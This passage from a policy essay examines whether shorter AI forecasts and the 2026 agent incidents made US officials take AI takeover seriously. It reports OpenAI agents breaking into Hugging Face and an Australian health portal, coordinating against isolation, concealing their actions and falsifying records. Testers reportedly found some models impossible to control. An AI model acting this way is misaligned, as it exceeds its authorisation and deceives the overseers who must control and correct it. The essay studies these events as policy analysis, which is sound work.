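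Wiblin suggests attaching AI rules to must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily do without. Yearly budgets make it hard for an agency to plan, but they give Congress a regular chance to add conditions to a bill that a president is reluctant to veto. But the party's leaders would have to risk a partial government shutdown over an issue that Gallup's respondents ranked tenth out of eleven.

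## Shorter capability timelines

If elections limit an official's horizon to a few years, a danger should matter more to her once it is expected within those years. Claim 7 is that officials should therefore neglect AI takeover less as forecasts of advanced AI move closer. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier by a year or more within days of each other, so the claim now applies to a real case.

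### Where the forecasts stand

The largest move came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which exists once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. On 10 November 2026, every member of the team expected a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

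Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had given a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

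Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI having so large an effect on progress by November. Such a surprising result justifies a large update only if the measurement is sound, and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated simpler trends, which suggested that a SAR would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

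The laboratories' own statements also suggest shorter timelines. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic has already crossed it. *2027*, a post in therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. A company about to sell shares gains from seeming close to a breakthrough, although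 investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1.

Naam disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than its benchmark results suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about different companies. thezvi accepts the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

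Larger panels give later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence under its demanding definition. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, listed earlier dates in July 2026.

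| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | December 2024 |
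| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

Differing definitions account for much of the spread in forecasts. The same researchers gave dates 56 years apart for two similar-sounding milestones, and AI Impacts is not sure why. Officials can find a respectable forecast whether they want to treat the problem as urgent or dismiss it.

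Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give slightly less weight to panels that predict later dates, but 18 months of benchmark gains don't establish when AI will be able to do every job.

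The dates in the table are for abilities, not a takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came closer to dating a takeover when he said, according to thezvi, that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median chance of 10 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no date.

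### What a nearer date is worth to an official

One small calculation combines present bias with electoral horizons. Imagine an official who cares about a harm only if she is still in office when it happens. She faces an election every two years and wins each with a probability of 0.7. Her present-bias factor β is also 0.7, and she doesn't discount the future in any other way. If *n* elections come before the harm, its weight in her decision is

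weight = 0.7 × 0.7ⁿ

A takeover ten years off comes after five elections, so its weight is 0.7 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.12. If the takeover is four years off, only two elections come first and the weight is 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34. Moving the forecast six years closer nearly triples the weight, as expected under claim 7.

The increase comes entirely from the official's better chance of still being in office. Present bias contributes nothing, since β multiplies near and distant harms alike. With a β of 0.95, the weights are 0.16 and 0.47, and their ratio is unchanged. If the official holds a safe seat and wins nine elections in ten, the weights are 0.41 and 0.57, a rise of little more than a third.

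The assumption that she cares only about harms that occur while she is in office also fits a scandal better than a takeover, which would affect her in retirement too. If she cares half as much about harms that come after she has left, a timeline six years shorter raises the weight by just over a quarter, from 0.41 to 0.52. A shorter timeline should therefore matter most to officials who are insecure in their jobs and think mainly about blame. Officials who already care about the harm for its own sake have less reason to change their minds when the date moves.

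### Policy lead time

A nearer date also leaves less time for policies to take effect. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. An AI department would probably need at least as long, since there are few experienced inspectors to hire and little agreement about what they should inspect.

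Suppose the official values preventing a takeover at 40 at full weight, and can choose between two measures that would work equally well if in place in time. An inspectorate has a downside of 10 for her and takes three years to set up. An emergency pause on training new models has a downside of 15, because companies and investors will object loudly, but takes effect within months.

| Takeover expected in | Weight | Value of the inspectorate | Value of the pause |
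|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.12 | −5.3 | −10.3 |
| 6 years | 0.24 | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| 4 years | 0.34 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | −10 (too late) | +4.6 |

The official does nothing when the takeover is ten years away and sets up the inspectorate when it is four years away. At two years she cares more than before, but the inspectorate would open a year after the takeover, so the pause is the only useful measure left. If the inspectorate took seven years to set up, she would never build it, because by the time she cared enough to fund it, it would open too late to help.

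The figures are invented, but the pattern follows if her motive grows as the date approaches and careful measures take time. The first half of claim 7 can therefore be true without leading to better policy. Shorter timelines may push officials straight from doing nothing to supporting something drastic, without first hiring inspectors.

The deadline may also be earlier than it looks. thezvi distinguishes the time until a visible takeover from the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Voters would react to the visible event, but a preventive measure has to work before the point of no return. If the takeover is four years away and the point of no return is two years away, the official has the motive of someone with four years left, but the inspectorate is already too late.

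American legislators face a version of this problem. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the incremental pace of legislating is an obstacle for the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a SAR will exist within that year. According to The Standard, both bills to ban superintelligence went to committee in September 2026, the House bill to Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to Commerce, Science and Transportation. The House bill's pause on development at least deals with lead time, because the new department could hire its staff before the pause ended. On the Forecasting Research Institute experts' dates, Congress would have time to create the department, identify its mistakes and reform it twice.

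Legislators could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what happens when AI systems reach a certain capability. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested something similar at the end of November. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes them as writing that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds" should require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards. A legislator can vote for such a rule without choosing between forecasts of 2027 and 2050, and if AI stalls below the threshold, the rule costs the industry little. But regulators still need to hire people who can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, which takes time.

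Companies can act much faster. Phillips reports that in the same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. A company can start such a measure the day it announces it, but it can also stop at any time, and its rivals need not join in.

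### An experiment with three dates

The calculation assumes that the official believes the date she hears. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how the public responds to dates. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival year for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no date.

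Participants then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

Earlier dates did not generally raise concern about job loss, or support for retraining, basic income or limits on automation. Together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies. Taken separately, only the 2060 group worried significantly more about losing their jobs. According to the university's account, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that difference was presumably small enough to be due to chance.

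At an ordinary discount rate of 3 per cent a year, someone answering in 2024 should have given 94 per cent of full weight to a harm in 2026 and 33 per cent to the same harm in 2060. People given a forecast of 2026 should therefore have been much more worried than people given a forecast of 2060, unless they thought worrying was pointless or the forecast was wrong.

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have sounded more believable than a claim that machines would take over the work of teachers and nurses within two years. Credibility can outweigh discounting. If someone gives the 2026 forecast a 20 per cent chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 70 per cent chance, the discounted weights are about 0.19 and 0.23, so the distant date worries them more. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test this explanation, since they didn't ask how believable people found the experts.

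The result could also be due to chance. The effect was significant for 2060 and not for 2026 or 2030, but this does not prove that the 2060 group worried more than the other two, because the differences between the groups may not be statistically significant. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. It could have missed a smaller difference. The experiment is good evidence that the date had no large effect, but weak evidence that a distant date worries people more.

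The study's implications for takeover are less clear. Job loss is a familiar harm, and the remedies in the survey can still help after it happens. A worker who lost her job in 2026 could retrain in 2027, so a nearer date gives her little reason to demand the policy sooner. Policies to prevent a takeover work only if they are in place beforehand, so the date should matter more. But if people in 2024 found a near date for automated office work hard to believe, they would probably have found a near date for a takeover even harder to believe.

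The survey's main limitation for officials is that its participants had no office to lose, whereas in the calculation nearly all the extra weight of a near date came from the official's chance of still being in her post. The result therefore counts against the psychological half of claim 7, that nearness alone creates concern, but does not test the electoral half.

### Forecasts that slip

Officials who followed AI 2027 have already seen its forecast pushed back once. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the scenario treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year. An update at the end of December 2025 moved autonomous coding into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the team's own timelines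 had been longer than 2027 even when it published. Few readers probably noticed this, because a scenario has to give every event a date, and a date is easier to remember than a probability distribution.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reports that Vice President Vance had mentioned AI 2027, and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Marcus had dismissed the scenario from the start, so he was not a neutral witness to the reaction. He concluded that the AI it described was never going to arrive in Trump's second term and that national policy needed rethinking.

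The forecasts then shortened again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August the AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter. The METR report followed, and the forecasts returned to 2027. An official who read only the headlines would have seen 2027, then the 2030s, then 2027 again within 19 months.

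Good forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but each revision gives an official an excuse to wait for the next one. How good that excuse is depends on how far her trust in the forecasters has fallen. With the weights from the earlier calculation, an official who halves her trust still gives a takeover four years away a weight of 0.17, more than the 0.12 she would give one ten years away that she fully believed in. Her trust would have to fall by about two-thirds before the nearer date stopped mattering more. One slip probably doesn't reduce most people's trust that much, though it may have done so for Krishnan.

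A later forecast also gives officials more time to prepare. When the forecast for superintelligence moved from 2027 to 2034, there was again time to build an inspectorate that takes three years to set up, but the official's weight on the harm fell to about 0.17, too low for her to fund it. thezvi's advice suits this problem better than planning around a single date. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

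### What officials have said about near dates

Few officials have publicly cited a year when arguing for action. Senator Sanders came close to the forecasters' sense of urgency in a speech on 2 December 2026, when he called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In the passages that Phillips quotes, Sanders cited the pace of progress, voters' hostility to AI in the midterms, and the developers' own view that the technology has a significant chance of "eliminating our species". None of these arguments includes a date that could later slip by three years.

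The new forecasts are unlikely to have persuaded him, since he proposed the ban seven weeks before Lifland and colleagues published theirs. A SAR would arrive before his term ends whether it came in 2027 or 2030, so by that calculation the change should have made no difference to him.

President Trump is a better test, because his second term ends in January 2029 and he cannot stand again. An official in his position who cared only about harms during their time in office would give a takeover a weight of 0.7 if it came before the term ended and zero if it came after. In December 2025, the forecast date for superintelligence slipped from within Trump's term to about five years after it. The forecasts of November 2026 moved the most important milestones back within the term. If near dates drive officials' concern, the White House should have become more worried about losing control of AI between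 early 2026 and the end of that year.

There is no public evidence that the new forecasts have had this effect. AP reported on 4 December that Trump still resisted anything that might hinder the industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, and encouraged companies to police themselves. He and the companies' chief executives signed their voluntary accord in September, before the new forecasts. He may not believe the forecasts, or he may think the greater danger is a Chinese company reaching those capabilities first, in which case an earlier date is a reason to hurry. Less than a month had passed since the AI Futures Project's update, and presidents have sometimes taken longer than that to change their minds.

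## When real incidents replace forecasts

An official may also stop treating a danger as remote because something like it has happened. Claim 7 mentions only dates, but a real incident would reduce hypothetical distance, the dimension on which takeover differs most clearly from misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If officials neglected takeover because of its hypothetical distance, they should have begun to treat it more like misuse after these disclosures.

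### Learning from description and from experience

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber tried to explain why global warming frightened so few people. Someone can learn about flood risk from a description, such as a 1 per cent annual chance of flooding on her street, or from experience, when her home floods. Weber argued that people take precautions when they worry, and that statistics rarely worry them as much as recent experience does. In most places, few people had yet noticed serious effects of warming in their own lives.

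People also treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In an experiment that Weber ran with Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and Ido Erev, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Most students who read the probabilities took the certain loss, while most who had to discover the outcomes by sampling each option took the gamble. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss, so she may choose as if it didn't exist. According to Weber, people worry too little about rare events on average, but too much just after one has occurred.

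Hardly any officials experienced the 2026 incidents directly. Engineers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had to deal with the attack, while a senator would only have read about it. Reading about a real attack might well have convinced her that such things are possible without causing her much dread.

Experience can also reassure people. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who had come through earlier hurricanes unharmed were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. People became complacent if they saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but not if they saw it as one that almost happened. So an AI break-in that caused little damage might have made officials more or less worried, depending on how they interpreted it.

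### What the agents did

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to confidential data on the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The next month, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Neither case fits the definition of misuse, because nobody directed the agents at those targets to do harm. They weren't takeovers either, since the agents gained no lasting power. Officials therefore had to choose what to compare them with. Comparing them to a burglary would lead officials to look for whoever was responsible and for the security weakness, while seeing them as the first stage of a takeover would lead officials to ask what more capable agents might do and whether anyone could stop them.

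Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, preferred the ordinary comparison. His article in Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describes a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it" and found security flaws along the way. OpenAI did tell the agents to attempt advanced hacking, but not against Hugging Face. The agents had also organised themselves. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which found that roughly 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had looked for ways to conceal their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the reviewers found that agents had successfully falsified part of the record, though on a small scale.

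### July and August

Some American lawmakers feared catastrophe before any of this became public. Rep. Dave Min's office posted a news story about a House roundtable that spring at which, according to its headline, "fears of destruction followed". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how they split the 269-page draft into eleven bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, weeks after the draft's release, so the incident cannot be why the bill existed.

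On the same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* quotes Lieu using the language of takeover, saying that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". The bill's text is more precise than most official writing on the subject. According to HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ*, it defines a "loss of control scenario" as an AI model doing something dangerous that its developer did not intend. The British government had struggled to be as precise when a parliamentarian asked for a definition.

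But the bill might not have covered the attack that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a reportable incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The sponsors probably wrote much of the bill before the disclosure, then used the incident to argue for it.

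MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* quotes Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. "You knew this was coming for a long time, but it wasn't quite real," he told an audience of security specialists after the disclosure. "Now it is." His remark closely matches a change in hypothetical distance, but he was talking about a cyberattack by autonomous AI, which is quite different from AI systems holding power over people.

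House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that 29 lawmakers signed the one to OpenAI and 22 the one to Anthropic. In the letter to OpenAI, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, the lawmakers called the attack a "security incident" and raised the company's possible negligence and culpability. In the third letter, Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings and wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine", according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*.

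So on the same day, the same politician described the incidents as a breach with a responsible company and as a warning, depending on whom he was addressing. Even the warning was mostly about larger breaches. The letter to Johnson named hospitals and banks as the institutions at risk, and both could be harmed without an AI takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders went further that day and told the companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". He also mentioned new bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people, so his demand covered both misuse and loss of control.

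The official responses that month were all letters. The Next Web counted them and concluded: "No hearing. No subpoena. No rule." The Senate stayed in recess until 14 September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found that most lawmakers were occupied with other things.

### From September to the midterms

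In the week before 15 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and other alleged risks of AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the companies, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. The commission's powers concern how companies treat customers and rivals, so it was always likely to look for corporate wrongdoing.

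On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Calling the incidents warning shots treats them as disasters that almost happened. In the hurricane research, people who interpreted near misses this way stayed cautious. The lawmakers named critical infrastructure and the financial system as particular concerns. They also complained that OpenAI hadn't known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

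President Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax". He said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. This position is reasonable if AI agents are merely a new way of committing old crimes, but less so if the danger is a system that nobody can stop, because no prosecutor could act after a takeover.

Other officials compared the agents' actions to human crimes. La Opinión's *Fiscales de 24 estados de EE.UU. piden al Congreso regular la IA* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general, representing 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote in a letter that the actions would have been criminal if a human had committed them, and that OpenAI had not supervised the agents enough. Three House Democrats made the same comparison in a letter to five companies, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem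 ihlallerini talep etti*. They mentioned the Australian portal and warned that the next failure of control could be far more serious.

Trahan has proposed turning this comparison into law. According to National Law Review, her draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. A judge could apply such a rule to a hacked platform without deciding whether the system had intentions. Besides liability, the attorneys general asked for safety tests and international cooperation on highly advanced systems, which go beyond the usual response to a burglary.

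After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which Beijing called an AI dialogue, according to Reuters. The two governments might use the incident channel either to report a runaway system or to deny that an attack was deliberate.

The title of the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, suggests concern about takeover. According to AP, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Congress required much the same of public companies in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Officials seem to have chosen a remedy they already knew, but left it voluntary.

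Some Republican senators objected to the catastrophic predictions themselves. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, relaying an Axios report from the autumn, says that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive of causing panic. Critics of Anthropic, who had little patience for talk about the end of humanity, also complained that the company had been slow to tell the authorities that its models had got into government websites.

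House Democrats' language changed most clearly on 28 October. Representative Zoe Lofgren's office announced, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, that Democratic committee leaders had asked leading AI companies to report "misalignment" and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Misalignment refers to what the system was trying to do, not to whose computer it entered. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets the same deadline for removing fake intimate images. But platforms that ignore the Act can face penalties, whereas the lawmakers were then in the minority and could only ask.

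Three days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. The request makes more sense if the lawmakers doubted that OpenAI could judge for itself when its systems were safe than if they saw only a security lapse, which the company could fix before resuming.

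### After the midterms

Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

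In the same month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, which covers both a loss of control and an ordinary hack.

Neither bill had passed the House by the end of November. Lieu, whose colleagues had elected him to a leadership post, wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended on 3 January. In late November Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that testers had sometimes found them impossible to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz calling it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the new year, an objection that applied to his own party as much as any other.

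Lawmakers' attention had meanwhile moved to other issues. Weber describes a "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one risk displaces concern about another. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have said they will investigate. On 1 December its four newest entries concerned Nvidia's chips, surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, and Google's treatment of schools. National Law Review's lawyers expect that comprehensive legislation will not pass without a major AI incident, which implies that they did not consider the summer's incidents major.

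### Concrete loss of control, or familiar hacking

The argument that the incidents made takeover concrete rests on measures that would be odd responses to hacking alone, such as a federal power to shut systems down, a request for reports of misalignment, and audits of self-improvement. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, argues that a vivid example counts for more in politics than an abstract warning. Few American texts in the official record to June 2026 had specified who must do what about loss of control, but by December several proposals did.

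Officials appear to have treated the incidents as hacking, judging by the words and institutions they used most. They wrote about breaches, negligence and crimes that a human might have committed. They turned to the Federal Trade Commission, state prosecutors, auditors and the department that already handles cyberattacks. This matches the earlier finding that officials act more readily on a harm when an institution already exists to deal with it.

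Both readings are partly right. The incidents seem to have made loss of control concrete as a kind of industrial accident. Officials could picture agents escaping again and reaching a hospital or a bank, and they proposed rules to address that. Most did not describe a takeover. Sanders and the other sponsors of a superintelligence ban did, but Sanders treated the incidents as one argument among several.

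Treating these incidents as a familiar problem such as cybercrime may not be a mistake. Rules that make companies monitor their agents, report escapes and keep a working off switch would reduce the risk of takeover even if the officials who wrote them were thinking only of cybercrime. But officials might stop there. Weber reports that people often take one precaution against a risk and then feel that they have dealt with it, which she calls the single-action bias. Once an auditor has signed off on a company's internal controls, a minister may be less inclined to ask what the auditor could do about a system that no longer obeys the company.

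### Why the order of events doesn't settle the cause

Officials proposed more after July than before it, but several other influences changed over the same months.

| Official step | What else had just changed |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | The Commerce Department had restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, and AI safety groups were backing the bill |
| Letter about "warning shots", 15 September | Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, and a former Anthropic researcher had accused developers of gambling with people's lives |
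| 48-hour reporting request, 28 October | The midterm elections were six days away |
| Outline of the revised FRONTIER Act, 19 November | Democrats had won both houses, METR had reported faster AI research at Anthropic, and forecasters had moved their dates earlier |

The sequence of events could be misleading in the case of the revised FRONTIER Act. Its audits of self-improvement are among the clearest signs of concern about takeover in any of these bills, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not building better successors. The audits match METR's report and the shorter forecasts much more closely. They may also reflect the election, since a party about to control Congress has less reason to write a bill its opponents will accept.

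Lobbying changed too. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told senators on 16 September that AI posed "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and wrote of "loss-of-control incidents". Officials who later used similar phrases may have taken them from such letters. OpenAI also endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A lawmaker might support audits more readily once a major company has stopped objecting, even if her view of the danger hasn't changed.

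Several of the most vocal officials had also been worried long before the incidents. In 2023 Lieu and Representative Don Beyer sponsored a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. The incidents probably strengthened these officials' arguments more than they changed their beliefs. Similarly, in the climate experiments, making a danger feel near led people to rely more on the fear they already had. The same effect would explain why Trump, who had shown little fear of losing control of AI, called the warnings a hoax.

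Even if the incidents did cause officials to act, psychological distance need not have been the reason, because the incidents were also evidence. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI agents would ever escape and work together against their developer's wishes, and a 5 per cent chance that such an escape would end in takeover. Her estimate of the chance of takeover by this route was 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. After the Hugging Face incident, the first probability is 100 per cent, which raises her estimate to 5 per cent. She should be five times as concerned, even if the extra weight *w* she gives to things that feel near has not changed.

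She might also revise the second number. If she concludes from the agents' containment that companies can usually stop an escape, she might lower it to 1 per cent, which would return her estimate to where it began. If she is alarmed that companies took weeks or months to notice some of the break-ins, she might raise it. Two officials could therefore read the same report and reasonably reach opposite views about takeover.

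Comparing countries would help more than a longer record from Washington. Australian officials faced no federal election in 2026, and the portal breach led to a hearing there. If they came to speak of takeover as often as American officials did, the midterms could hardly be the main cause. But the Australians would still have read the same forecasts and heard from some of the same campaigners. Researchers would need to ask officials about both kinds of harm before and after a disclosure to separate those influences from the effect of the incidents.
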